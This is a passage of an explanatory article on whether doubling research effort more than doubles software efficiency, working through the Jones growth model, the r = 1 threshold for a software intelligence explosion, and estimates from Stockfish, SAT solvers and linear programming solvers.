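# Does doubling research effort more than double software efficiency? Evidence from SAT solvers, linear programming, Stockfish and machine learning

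## What r measures and why one is the threshold

The returns to research effort, usually written r, are the number of times a technology's efficiency doubles, in the long run, each time the effort spent on improving it doubles. The measure comes from economics, and economists have studied these returns for computer chips, crop yields, medicine and whole national economies. More recently, a few researchers have estimated them for software, largely to learn whether AI progress would speed up or fade if AI systems did all the research that improves AI, on a fixed stock of computers.

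Better software lets the same computers do more research, and more research makes better software. But researchers find the easy improvements first, and each can be made only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data scraped from the web, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data used to train it. Progress accelerates only if the gains feed back into research faster than new ones become harder to find. At least in the simplest model, the value of r determines whether this happens.

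### The Jones model

That model is a single equation, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe productivity growth in whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods that is also the source of many of the software estimates, write it as:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

A is efficiency. For software, A doubles when the computation a program needs to reach a fixed level of performance falls by half. The left-hand side is the growth rate of A, the proportion by which efficiency rises per year. I is research input, which might be a count of researchers, papers or experiments. The constant θ sets the overall pace of growth and makes the units match.

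The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly the rate of progress responds to research input at a given moment. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if λ is 0.5, because people duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Each time efficiency doubles, the growth rate falls by a factor of 2^β unless research input rises to make up for it.

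So a constant number of researchers cannot keep efficiency growing at a constant percentage as long as β is above zero. Research input has to grow too, and r tells us how fast. Suppose that efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates. The left-hand side of the equation is then constant, so the right-hand side must be constant as well, and that happens only if I^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β. Efficiency therefore rises in proportion to I^(λ/β). Define

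r = λ/β

and each doubling of research input multiplies efficiency by 2^r. At r = 2 efficiency quadruples. At r = 0.5 it rises by 41 per cent.

### Closing the loop

Nothing so far is peculiar to AI. The threshold appears when the technology under study starts doing the research. Suppose that AI systems do all of it, and that the stock of computers, c, never changes. Let A measure how much research labour one unit of computing supplies. Total research input is then the stock of computers times their efficiency, I = cA. Put that into the Jones equation and it becomes:

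(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

Everything on the right side of the equation is constant except A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, whereas if λ is smaller, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises. The threshold is λ = β, or r = 1, where the growth rate is constant and efficiency grows exponentially.

Counting in doublings gives the same result. A doubling of research input eventually produces r doublings of efficiency, and in this closed loop each doubling of efficiency is also a doubling of research input. When r is above one, each doubling therefore leads to more than one further doubling, and when r is below one, it leads to less than one. The survey's three authors worked at Epoch AI, whose companion article, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, borrows the labels "foom" for the first outcome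 and "fizzle" for the second.

Other papers express the condition differently. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a sum, φ + λ > 1, where φ stands for 1 − β. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, multiplies the equation through by A and uses the letter r for the resulting exponent, 1 + λ − β. All three conditions have the same threshold, λ = β, but elsewhere the ratio differs from Ord's exponent. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and Ord's exponent is 1.1.

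Whether r is slightly above or slightly below one determines whether successive doublings of efficiency get faster or slower. Suppose β = 1 and λ = 1.2. The growth rate is then proportional to A^0.2, so it rises by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, each time efficiency doubles. Each doubling therefore takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before. The durations form a geometric series, so infinitely many doublings would take a finite time, 1/(1 − 0.87) or about 7.7 times the length of the first. With λ = 0.83, each doubling takes about 1.12 times as long as the one before, and the series has no finite sum. The table gives the times if the first doubling takes one year.

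| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the one before | Time for ten doublings | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.871 | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.933 | 7.5 years | 14.9 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 years | no limit |
| 0.83 | 1 | 0.83 | 1.125 | 18 years | no limit |

Ten doublings are a thousandfold gain in efficiency. At r = 0.83 that gain still arrives, but it takes three times as long as at r = 1.2 with the same β. "Fizzle" is therefore slightly misleading, because progress slows but does not stop.

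The second row halves both exponents because a λ of 1.2 is hard to defend. Economists normally cap λ at one, since a higher value would mean that doubling the number of researchers working at the same time more than doubles the rate of progress. Halving the exponents leaves r unchanged but nearly doubles the time to the end of the series. So r determines whether the loop accelerates, but an estimate of r alone can't tell us how fast, because the speed of the acceleration depends on λ − β, which equals β(r − 1).

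The finite total should not be taken literally either. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects efficiency to become infinite on a particular date; the usual view is that some limit outside the model would apply first. He also objects that the equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas AI development happens in cycles: researchers design a system, train it, and use it to help develop the next one. If no cycle can be shorter than some fixed minimum time, only finitely many fit before any given date, so efficiency stays finite however much each cycle adds. Growth can still be faster than any exponential. Below, r above one means acceleration for a period of unknown length.

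### The naive estimate

The quickest way to estimate r needs only two numbers. Take logarithms of both sides of the Jones equation and differentiate with respect to time. If efficiency is growing at a constant rate g_A and research input at a constant rate g_I, the result is λ g_I = β g_A, and so

r = g_A / g_I

If a field's efficiency grew by 30 per cent a year while its research community grew by 20 per cent a year, the naive estimate of r would be 30/20, or 1.5. Much of the literature on software relies on this calculation, because for many fields the only available evidence on efficiency is an average growth rate over a decade or two.

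The trouble starts when growth is not steady. Differentiate again without assuming that g_A is constant, write h for the proportional rate at which g_A itself is changing, and the ratio becomes

g_A / g_I = r − h / (β g_I)

The naive estimate is too high when progress is slowing down, which makes h negative, and too low when progress is speeding up. For example, a research community that stops growing still makes discoveries for years, at a declining rate. Efficiency growth is then positive while input growth is zero, so the naive estimate is infinite whatever the true r is.

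The error is small when β is large, because the field then settles quickly into the growth rate that its inputs can sustain. Erdil and colleagues state the same condition in terms of λ, saying that dividing the growth rates works well if inputs rise throughout and λ is large enough, but can mislead badly if λ is small. For the chess engine Stockfish, the software with the most detailed record, their naive estimate is almost three times the value they get by fitting the full model.

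The division is legitimate only when growth is steady and exponential, but under that condition no method can recover λ and β separately, because a fast-growing input with a small λ looks exactly like a slow-growing input with a large one. An analyst with two smooth curves can therefore learn r but not the individual exponents. With bumpy curves, the analyst may be able to estimate both, but has to fit the model properly. In either case, the division assumes that the chosen input influenced progress and does not test whether it did.

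### Runtime, training and sample efficiency

"Efficiency" has meant one thing up to this point, but the published estimates measure three.

- Runtime efficiency concerns the computation that a finished program uses when it runs, such as the time a chess engine needs to play at a given strength.
- Training efficiency concerns the computation that goes into producing a model with a given score on some test.
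- Sample efficiency concerns how much experience a learning system needs, for example how many rounds of a game it must play before it plays well.

The threshold argument requires A to measure runtime efficiency, because its feedback step, I = cA, holds only if doubling A doubles the research labour that the same computers supply. If running an AI researcher takes half as much compute, the same machines can run twice as many. Halving the compute needed for training lets developers produce the next model sooner or train a larger one, but it doesn't change the number of copies the same machines can run. Sample efficiency is even less directly related to the supply of research labour.

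The estimates measure different kinds of efficiency. Those for chess, SAT solvers (programs that decide whether a logical formula can be made true) and linear programming (finding the best value of a linear objective under linear constraints) concern runtime. The computer vision estimate concerns training, and the one for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, concerns samples. In its comparison of these fields, Epoch AI therefore warns that r = 1 does not always mark a qualitative change. A training-efficiency estimate of 1.4 tells us about the returns to machine learning research, but it does not by itself show that they are high enough for explosive growth.

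Tadepalli also counts better work at the same computing cost as a gain in efficiency. For example, he treats writing better code for the same cost as equivalent to writing the old code for less. He uses "capability" for learning to do a research task that AI could not do before. The simple argument leaves capability gains out because it starts with AI that can already do everything. For the same reason, Ord calls the process a "labour explosion" instead of an intelligence explosion, since the number of researchers soars while each stays as clever as before. He regards this model of the process as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also spend effort on becoming more intelligent.

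### A yardstick: the American economy

Values of r near one are hard to interpret without a comparison. The best-known comparison is with the United States economy, where A is total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, 2017) measured research input as spending on intellectual property divided by the earnings of highly educated workers, which is roughly the number of researchers the money could hire. That number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has fallen somewhat, so growth per researcher has fallen by a factor of 41. They found the same pattern in narrower fields. For example, doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers by the time they wrote as it had in the early 1970s.

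The version of the article published in 2020 estimates β for the whole economy at about 3.1, assuming λ is one, so r is about 0.32. Erdil and colleagues re-examined the data for 1948 to 2014. Productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research input by 5.15 per cent, so the naive estimate of r is 0.27. They then fitted a version of the Jones model that allows for random fluctuations and got about 0.25.

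At r = 0.32, doubling productivity takes nearly nine times the research input, and at r = 0.25 it takes sixteen times. If software had the exponents of the 2020 estimate and AI did all the research on fixed hardware, each doubling of efficiency would take more than four times as long as the one before.

The yardstick is less reliable than the closeness of the three figures suggests. Research input and productivity both rose so smoothly that the correlation between them is 0.974. Erdil and colleagues estimate that, as a result, the 67 years of data have about as much power to separate λ from β as three independent observations would. When they refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, λ came out negative in six, as if extra research slowed progress. A formal test could not rule out that λ is zero and the measured research had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). If λ is positive,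 the estimate of the ratio is much more precise, with a standard error of only 0.056. So 0.25 to 0.32 is a reasonable range for a reader who already believes that research drives productivity, but the data are weak evidence for that belief.

The threshold of one applies when only software improves. If the economy also turns its output into more machines, and those machines do the research, the condition for explosive growth is r + α > 1, where α is the exponent on capital in the production of output. An r well below one can meet this condition. Epoch AI calls the software-only scenario conservative in this respect because it holds hardware fixed, which raises the threshold for r.

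### What the argument assumes

The most obvious assumption in I = cA is full automation, meaning that AI does every research task. If people still had to do some essential part of the research, abundant AI labour would sit idle waiting for them. Tadepalli drops this assumption, which adds a second condition to his model besides the one on efficiency: the share of tasks that only people can do must shrink fast enough.

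The argument also treats research labour as a single quantity, so that enough weak researchers always equal a strong one. Tadepalli's example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. On this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. That is hard to believe, and the assumption is no safer when the weak researchers are copies of a mediocre AI.

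The model also assumes that thinking is the only input. Real AI research also uses computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu show that if thinking is a poor substitute for computing power, the loop explodes only if ideas get easier to find as efficiency rises. Under that condition, human researchers alone would have produced an explosion.

Finally, the argument assumes that λ and β stay constant. Every estimate of these exponents comes from a period in which people did most of the research and the number of researchers grew at ordinary rates. The argument applies the same exponents to a period when research input might grow a thousandfold without any change in the computers. Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, meaning a self-sustaining acceleration from better software alone, rely on both the threshold and this extrapolation.

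## Stockfish: eleven years of progress in one chess engine

Stockfish is a free chess program that volunteers have been improving since 2008, and it now plays far better than any human. It is the best-documented software in the literature on r. Whenever the developers change the program, they estimate how much stronger it has become and publish a record of the experiments behind the change. This gives analysts detailed data on both progress and effort over time. Epoch AI therefore gives its estimate of r for Stockfish more weight than its estimates for other software. The Stockfish estimate is the only one of these below one.

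### The public record

Developers test changes to Stockfish on Fishtest, a platform that runs games between the changed program and the existing one on volunteers' computers. Most changes make very little difference, so it takes a great many games to tell a good one from a bad one. Under the procedure in Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, a change has to succeed in fast games and then in slower ones. At each stage, Fishtest runs games until the evidence for or against a small gain passes a fixed threshold.

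Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250126-2142* (2025), a page from a site that tests new versions independently, gives an example. In January 2025 a developer altered some penalties in the part of Stockfish that searches through possible moves. The new version won 306 more games than it lost in the fast stage, which took 28,096 games, and 365 more in the slow stage, which took 58,086. The second margin is worth about two points in Elo, the rating system that chess players use. A player rated 100 points above their opponent should score 64 per cent.

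The developers also measure accumulated progress with "regression tests", in which the current version plays an older release. In August 2020, each test consisted of 40,000 games, with 60 seconds per player plus 0.6 seconds per move, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. The results still contain some noise. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, an apparent fall in strength between two tests often lies within the error bounds.

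Erdil and colleagues took 255 Elo measurements from the regression tests, roughly one every two weeks. They measured research input by the number of tests Fishtest completed each day. Their paper dates the series from 2013 to 2024, but its references give July 2023 as the date of access, so the data probably cover about ten years.

### From Elo to efficiency

To turn an Elo gain into an efficiency gain, one asks how much extra computing time the old version would need to play as well as the new one. Erdil and colleagues use the formula

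factor = exp(ΔElo / 142.987)

A gain of 99 Elo counts as a doubling, because 142.987 × ln 2 is 99.1. The two-point change of January 2025 counts as about 1.5 per cent. *Useful data*, a page of the Stockfish developers' experiments, reports that making the program 1 per cent faster adds 1.43 Elo in slow games, which matches the formula's constant. The developers recommend that figure only for speedups below about 5 per cent, but the formula applies it to gains of any size.

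The resulting efficiency curve rises in small steps, apart from one large jump in August 2020. Until then, Stockfish had evaluated positions with hand-written rules. On 6 August, according to the Stockfish blog, the developers added NNUE, an "efficiently updatable" neural network, to the main program. A chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so Stockfish can update the previous calculation instead of starting again. When the developers later disabled this shortcut as an experiment, the program ran 46 per cent slower and lost about 68 Elo.

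Even with the shortcut, the network roughly halved the number of positions that Stockfish could examine per second. But it evaluated them so much better that the program still gained at least 80 Elo, according to *Stockfish NNUE*, a history of the method. The formula converts 80 Elo into a 1.75-fold gain in efficiency. The Computer Chess Index (2026), which rates successive releases, puts the total difference between Stockfish 11 (January 2020) and Stockfish 12 (September 2020) at 105 Elo in slow games, or slightly more than a doubling of efficiency. Stockfish 11 had added 61 Elo in nearly fourteen months.

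### A model that allows for luck

The Jones equation describes smooth progress, and this curve is not smooth. To fit one to the other, Erdil and colleagues first rewrite the equation so that it describes a step between two dates. Multiply both sides by A^β, and the left-hand side becomes the rate of change of A^β/β, while the right-hand side becomes θI^λ. Adding up from one date to the next gives

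(A₂^β − A₁^β) / β = θS

where A₁ and A₂ are efficiency at the two dates and S is the accumulated effort between them, the integral of I^λ over time. So if one measures progress by the rise in A^β, it is simply proportional to effort.

Luck then enters as a random term:

(A₂^β − A₁^β) / β ≈ μS + c A₁^(β−β/α) S^(1/α) Z

Here μ replaces θ as the typical yield of a unit of effort, c sets the amount of noise, and Z is a random draw from a "stable" distribution. In a stable distribution, the sum of several independent draws has a distribution of the same shape as a single draw, which is convenient because regression tests come at irregular intervals. The parameter α controls how often extreme values occur. At α = 2 the noise follows a bell curve, and large jumps are practically impossible. Large jumps become more common at lower values of α, and Erdil and colleagues choose a version in which the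 jumps go only upwards.

This matters because NNUE brought a sudden doubling in 2020, in a series that normally moves by a few per cent. If the noise followed a bell curve, such a jump would be so improbable that the fitting procedure would distort the other parameters to make it less so. A lower α allows the jump to be explained as rare good luck, although jumps that large are still uncommon in simulations of the fitted model.

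Erdil and colleagues fitted the equation by maximum likelihood. For any candidate values of β, λ, α, μ and c, the equation gives the probability of each observed step in efficiency, given the number of tests that Fishtest ran in between. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole record, and a computer searches for the values that make it highest. To measure how much the results depend on chance, they repeated the fit on 100 resampled versions of the data. The standard errors in brackets below come from the spread of those results. They used the same method for the American economy, with noise that follows a bell curve.

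| | Stockfish | American economy |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.476 (0.066) | 5.42 (2.51) |
| λ | 0.392 (0.079) | 1.33 (0.82) |
| r | 0.825 (0.15) | 0.25 (0.056, if λ is positive) |
| p-value for the hypothesis that λ = 0 | 0.004 | 0.13 |

With these exponents, doubling the number of tests initially raises the growth rate of efficiency by 31 per cent. Each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 28 per cent if the number of tests stays the same. In the long run, twice as many tests make Stockfish 1.77 times as efficient as it would otherwise be.

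An r of 0.825 is slightly more than one standard error below the threshold of one. A rough 95 per cent interval runs from 0.53 to 1.12, so the data do not rule out values above one, and Epoch AI calls the result only "weak evidence" against runaway growth. Even if r is 0.825, progress would slow only gradually. If Stockfish's exponents held in the closed loop, each doubling would take 6 per cent longer than the one before. Ten doublings would take about thirteen times as long as the first, compared with ten times at r = 1.

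The separate values of λ and β are more informative for Stockfish than for the economy, because the amount of testing on Fishtest fluctuated much more than American research did. These fluctuations make it possible to see whether progress sped up when there were more tests.

Including the effect of testing improved the model somewhat. Erdil and colleagues compared the full model with one that fixes λ at zero, so that progress slows as efficiency rises but testing has no effect. If testing had no effect, an improvement in fit at least as large as the one they found would occur about four times in a thousand. They also fitted both models to the first 80 per cent of the data and used them to predict the rest. The full model gave the later data about sixteen times the probability, a difference of 2.79 nats in log-likelihood.

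The sixteen-to-one result is useful evidence, but it comes from a single split of the data, which Erdil and colleagues chose so that the earlier part would contain the NNUE jump. Had the jump fallen in the later part, both models would have been fitted only to years without large jumps, and the test would have favored whichever happened to give such a jump a higher probability. The choice is reasonable, but it shows how much a single event can influence a test of this kind, even with 255 data points.

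### Why the naive estimate is 2.4

Over the whole period, Stockfish's efficiency grew by an average of 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent. Dividing these averages gives a naive estimate for r of 0.55/0.23, or 2.4, which is far above the threshold.

The NNUE jump explains only a little of the difference. Removing a gain of 105 Elo from a ten-year record lowers average growth by about seven percentage points a year, and the naive estimate of r is still 2.1. The main reason for the difference, if the fitted exponents are right, is that growth was far from steady. If r is 0.825 and testing grows by 23 per cent a year, efficiency can grow by only about 19 per cent a year in the long run. Stockfish's efficiency was growing by 55 per cent a year, so the project was using up easy improvements nearly three times as fast as the growth in testing could offset. The growth rate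 should then have been falling by about 17 per cent of its value each year.

One can trace the whole path by running the Jones equation without noise. Suppose that testing grows by a constant 23 per cent a year and that efficiency growth averages 55 per cent over the first ten years. With Stockfish's exponents, the growth rate has to start very high and fall:

| Years from the start | Efficiency growth per year | Naive estimate at that moment |
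|---|---|---|
| 0 | 164% | 7.2 |
| 5 | 43% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 30% | 1.3 |
| 20 | 22% | 0.96 |
| Long run | 19% | 0.82 |

(These are continuous rates, the slope of the logarithm of efficiency, which is why they can exceed 100 per cent without anything odd happening.)

The adjustment is slow because both exponents are small. Even after twenty years, the naive estimate is about 17 per cent too high. The naive method also suits Stockfish poorly because Fishtest was new when the record began, so the data start with the most productive years of a new way of working.

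### What the tests measure

Progress was faster when there were more tests, but the fit doesn't establish that the tests caused it. Volunteers may offer more computing time, and developers may submit more changes, when they can see that improvements are easy to find. This may have happened in the summer of 2020, when NNUE's early results drew more people into testing and training networks. If so, part of the measured correlation comes from progress increasing effort, and the estimate of λ is too high. Developers may also test more when progress stalls, which would make the estimate too low.

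Economists call this problem endogeneity. The standard remedy is an instrument, something that changes the amount of research without affecting progress in any other way. For example, if a large donor of computers had to leave Fishtest for reasons unrelated to chess, one could look at what happened to progress afterwards. Erdil and colleagues found no instrument they trusted more than the assumption that effort does not respond to how promising the research looks. They accept that endogeneity could overturn their finding that testing matters.

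NNUE raises a different difficulty because it came from outside the project, from programs for shogi, or Japanese chess. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Stockfish's network kept a leftover from shogi in its design. It switched sides by rotating the board 180 degrees, which suits shogi's symmetry, whereas chess programmers would normally flip the board. The number of Fishtest tests does not include the shogi programmers' work, so the model treats the jump from NNUE as an unusually lucky return on Stockfish's own testing.

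Stockfish now also trains its networks on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, a separate chess project, according to the Stockfish 18 announcement. So some of the research input to Stockfish is the effort and computing power behind another engine. Erdil and colleagues use chess to illustrate the general problem of deciding whose research to count. One could count only the people who work on leading engines, or everyone in the world who does research on game-playing programs. The narrow group usually grows faster because it starts from almost nothing, and faster input growth means a lower r for the same progress.

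A Fishtest test consists mostly of computing time. The project regularly asks readers of its announcements to donate some, and in the March 2025 announcement of Stockfish 17.1 it called reliable testing resources "key for the progress of the engine". The number of tests also reflects human effort, because a person has to think of each change, but one developer can submit many variations of the same idea. The estimate is therefore probably closer to the returns to experiments than to the returns to people. We can't infer from it how much faster Stockfish would improve if twice as many programmers shared the same computers.

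This makes Stockfish less comparable to the closed loop, where better software supplies more research. Fishtest gives each player a fixed amount of time. If Stockfish becomes twice as efficient, it plays better chess in its 60 seconds, but games take just as long, so the same computers can't run more tests. Epoch AI raises the possibility that, in AI research generally, better software does little to reduce the computing power that experiments need.

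Tests also vary in how much computing time they use. A bad idea can fail quickly, while the small change of January 2025 needed 86,000 games. As gains shrink, they take more games to detect, so the average successful test probably uses more computing time than it once did. If the average over all tests rose too, research input measured in computing time grew by more than 23 per cent a year, and r is lower than 0.825.

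### How much is an Elo point worth?

Measuring output may be a larger problem than measuring input, because the estimate of r is proportional to the number of efficiency doublings each Elo point is assumed to represent. If each point really represents k times as many doublings as the formula assumes, refitting the model would leave λ unchanged and divide β by k, so r would be k times as high. For example, if a doubling were worth 82 Elo instead of 99, r would be one with the same data.

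The developers' measurements suggest that 99 Elo per doubling is too high for large gains. In one experiment from *Useful data*, they gave Stockfish eight times its normal time in slow games. Those three doublings should be worth 297 Elo by the formula. The measured gain was 218 Elo, or 73 per doubling, which would make r 1.12.

The exchange rate has also fallen as the program has improved. In very fast games, 20 per cent more time added 38 Elo to Stockfish 7's rating but only about 25 to Stockfish 15's. Assuming a constant exchange rate therefore understates recent efficiency gains and makes progress seem to slow down more than it did, which raises the fitted β and lowers r.

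The clearest example compares Stockfish 14, from July 2021, with Stockfish 17, from September 2024. In slow games with equal time, Stockfish 17 was 164 Elo stronger, which the formula converts into a 3.1-fold gain in efficiency. The developers also measured the gain directly by giving Stockfish 14 more time. In fast games, it needed about six times as much to match Stockfish 17. In slow games, they estimate that Stockfish 14 would need sixteen times as much, but this is an extrapolation. The games they list stop at eight times as much, which is already far more than 3.1, and Stockfish 17 was still 46 Elo ahead.

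The measured gain also depends on the opening positions. The 164 Elo gap came from openings that give one side an advantage, which developers use because the best engines otherwise draw almost every game. With more balanced openings, the same two programs were only 72 Elo apart, which the formula would convert to a 1.65-fold gain. A regression series that switched from balanced to unbalanced openings would therefore show a burst of progress even if the program hadn't changed. This error could push r in the other direction, but it probably wouldn't offset a difference as large as 3.1 against eight or more.

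None of these figures can simply replace the one in the formula, because the right exchange rate changed between 2013 and 2023. Correcting the series properly would require measuring the time handicap between every pair of successive versions. But a correction of about 20 per cent is enough to move the estimate from below one to above one, and the developers' experiments show larger discrepancies than that. The standard error of 0.15 does not include this uncertainty, because every resampled version of the data used the same formula.

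### Progress since 2023

The data end at about the time of Stockfish 16, released on 30 June 2023, so later releases offer a check. The project announced gains of up to 46 Elo from Stockfish 16 to 17 and up to another 46 from 17 to 18, which was released on 31 January 2026. Together that is at most 92 Elo in 2.6 years, or about 25 per cent a year by the formula.

If testing kept growing by 23 per cent a year, continuing the noiseless calculation from its tenth year gives a gain of 103 Elo over the same period. If efficiency had kept growing by 55 per cent a year, as the naive estimate of 2.4 implies for that growth in testing, the gain would have been about 204 Elo. Progress has slowed by roughly as much as the fitted exponents predict.

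Other sources give different figures but support a similar conclusion. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) reports that the newest build on 1 September 2026, four days before the release of Stockfish 19, beat Stockfish 15 by 131 ± 13 Elo in a 500-game match. Over the 4.4 years since Stockfish 15, this is 21 per cent a year. In the Computer Chess Index, Stockfish 18 is only 20 points above Stockfish 16 in slow games, but 38 above it in fast ones. Nearly every slow game at this level is a draw, which compresses the ratings.

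Progress also appears to have been faster during 2026. In SPCC's *decisiontime stats*, a set of results from an independent tester, a July build scored 68.5 per cent over 15,000 games, while Stockfish 18 scored 64.2 per cent. If both faced the same opponents, Stockfish gained about 33 Elo in less than six months.

The agreement with the fitted model is encouraging, but it depends on the same doubtful exchange rate. Between Stockfish 14 and 17, efficiency grew by 36 per cent a year according to the formula, but by 87 per cent a year according to the sixteenfold time handicap. If the higher figure is right, progress may not have slowed.

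By 2023 Fishtest could run on tens of thousands of processor cores, as the Stockfish project noted when it released version 16, but this does not show how many tests were completed. A count of recent tests would settle less than one might expect, because with a λ of only 0.39, it takes many years of extra testing before the effect stands out from the noise. If the number of completed tests stopped growing in mid-2023, the noiseless calculation gives 93 Elo by January 2026 instead of 103.

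## SAT solvers and linear programming: one average growth rate per field

Few programs have been measured as often as Stockfish, whose developers have tested its progress hundreds of times. For SAT solvers and linear programming solvers, the best evidence is one careful experiment per field, comparing programs written about twenty years apart. Erdil and colleagues calculated an average growth rate from each experiment and used it to estimate r. Their median estimates for runtime efficiency are 3.54 for SAT solvers and 1.08 for linear programming.

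### What the programs do

A SAT solver takes a list of conditions on variables that can be true or false, such as "A or B or not C". It has to find values that satisfy every condition or prove that there are none. Engineers use these programs to check circuit designs. A hundred variables have about 10^30 combinations of values, which is too many to try them all. In the early 1990s, a typical solver guessed a value for one variable, worked out what followed, and changed the guess if it led to a contradiction.

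In the late 1990s, solvers began to learn from contradictions. Suppose a solver has guessed 40 values when it reaches a contradiction that only three of them caused. An older solver changes its latest guess and may then reach the same contradiction thousands of times with different values for the other 37. A clause-learning solver adds a condition that forbids those three values from occurring together, which rules out all those repeats at once. Later programs simplify the formula before and during the search, choose their guesses better, restart more often, and discard learned conditions that turn out to be useless.

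Linear programming means finding the best value of a total under constraints, for example the cheapest mixture of animal feeds that supplies enough of each nutrient. The constraints define a many-sided shape called a polyhedron, and if a best solution exists, at least one lies at a corner. The simplex method moves from corner to corner along the edges, while interior-point methods, also called barrier methods, move through the interior. Before either starts, a step called presolve shrinks the problem by removing redundant constraints and variables whose values are already determined.

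Many practical problems are mixed-integer programs, which also require some variables to be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries a company buys. A solver first ignores this requirement and solves the ordinary linear program. If the answer is 3.4 lorries, it splits the problem into two cases, at most three lorries and at least four, and repeats the process in each. Some problems need hundreds of thousands of cases, so ruling out cases early can save far more time than speeding up the arithmetic.

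### Old SAT solvers on new computers

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, asked whether two decades of better software had helped more than two decades of better hardware. They ran three old solvers on a 2019 computer and three new solvers on a 1999 Pentium III. They tested each solver on an existing set of 200 formulas of varying difficulty, with a limit of 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory per formula.

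The two sides tied at 124 of 200 formulas, counting a formula as solved if at least one of a side's three solvers solved it. Individually, the new solvers on the old computer did slightly better, solving an average of 94 formulas against 80 for the old solvers on the new computer. The table also includes two solvers from the years in between, which Fichte and colleagues ran for reference.

| Solver | Year | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
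|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| MiniSat | 2008 | 84 | 178 |
| Lingeling | 2013 | 87 | 186 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

These counts of solved formulas don't translate directly into speed. A solver that becomes ten times faster might solve fifty more formulas or only three more, depending on how many it had already come close to solving. On hardware twenty years newer, Grasp solved almost no additional formulas, while siege solved two and a half times as many as before.

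Progress doesn't look steady either. On the 2019 computer, most of the improvement had arrived by 2008, partly because solvers can't get more than 200 out of 200. But results on the old computer are far from that ceiling, and they also show a large gain between 2003 and 2008, a smaller one by 2016, and then a decline. Fichte and colleagues suspect that developers have tuned the newest solvers so closely to modern machines that they run badly on old ones. If progress did slow, an average over the whole period will exaggerate r, as it did for Stockfish.

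The series also starts a few years too late to include the biggest improvement, the introduction of clause learning. All three of the old solvers already used it. Fichte and colleagues left out those that didn't because they solved fewer than 20 formulas even on the 2019 computer. For a cleaner comparison, they tested programs by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had implemented the older and newer methods in the same plain style. On the 2019 computer, his simple backtracking solver solved 4 formulas and his clause-learning solver solved 98.

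Nobody has measured more years because old solvers are hard to run. Fichte and colleagues compare the search for twenty-year-old programs to "digging through a burnt library". Siege's author had retired, and its source code seems to be lost. BerkMin, another well-known solver, survived only as a file that no recent version of Linux could open.

### Twenty years of linear programming

The evidence on linear programming is better, because *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) timed old and new software on the same computer. For each problem, it compared the fastest of three commercial solvers from 2000 to 2003 with the fastest of five from 2017 to 2020, because no solver is fastest on every problem. In an earlier set of tests, the fastest solver on a single problem could be up to 1,000 times as fast as the slowest.

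Both generations of solvers had 24 hours per problem. Of the 60 linear programs, both could solve 56, and the new solvers were about nine times as fast on average. Of the 339 mixed-integer programs, both could solve only 105, and on those the new solvers were about 50 times as fast. Koch and colleagues measured hardware separately by running the old code on a Pentium III and on the new processor, which was about 20 times as fast. Multiplying the hardware and software speed-ups gives a total of about 180 for linear programs and 1,000 for mixed-integer ones.

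*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a 2026 survey, puts the combined gain for mixed-integer programs at three to six orders of magnitude. The thousandfold figure is at the bottom of that range.

Part of the ninefold gain comes from using more processor cores, which doesn't count as a gain in efficiency in the Jones model. The new solvers could use up to eight cores at once, whereas most of the old code could use only one. Spreading the work over eight cores gives an answer sooner without reducing the amount of computation. Koch and colleagues also chose problems that were still difficult for modern solvers, and they think this favours the new software. However, the average leaves out the very large problems that the old programs couldn't hold in memory, which favours the old programs.

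For mixed-integer programs, the omissions are much more serious. The old solvers failed on 149 of the 240 problems in the standard test collection, even with a full day on a modern computer. The new solvers typically solved these 149 in under two minutes. An average over only the problems both generations can solve therefore excludes most of the progress.

There is no good way to include the old solvers' failures in the average speed-up. Counting each failure as a solve at exactly 24 hours gives an average of 335 on this collection. A one-hour limit gives 37, and multiplying the 24 hours by a penalty of 100, as some competitions do, gives 8,125. Koch and colleagues present these figures as a warning that one could make the speed-up almost as large as one likes.

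### From speed-ups to growth rates

Erdil and colleagues used the ninefold gain for linear programs, so the solvers' speed doubled 3.17 times in 20 years, or once every 6.31 years. That is a growth rate of 11 per cent a year.

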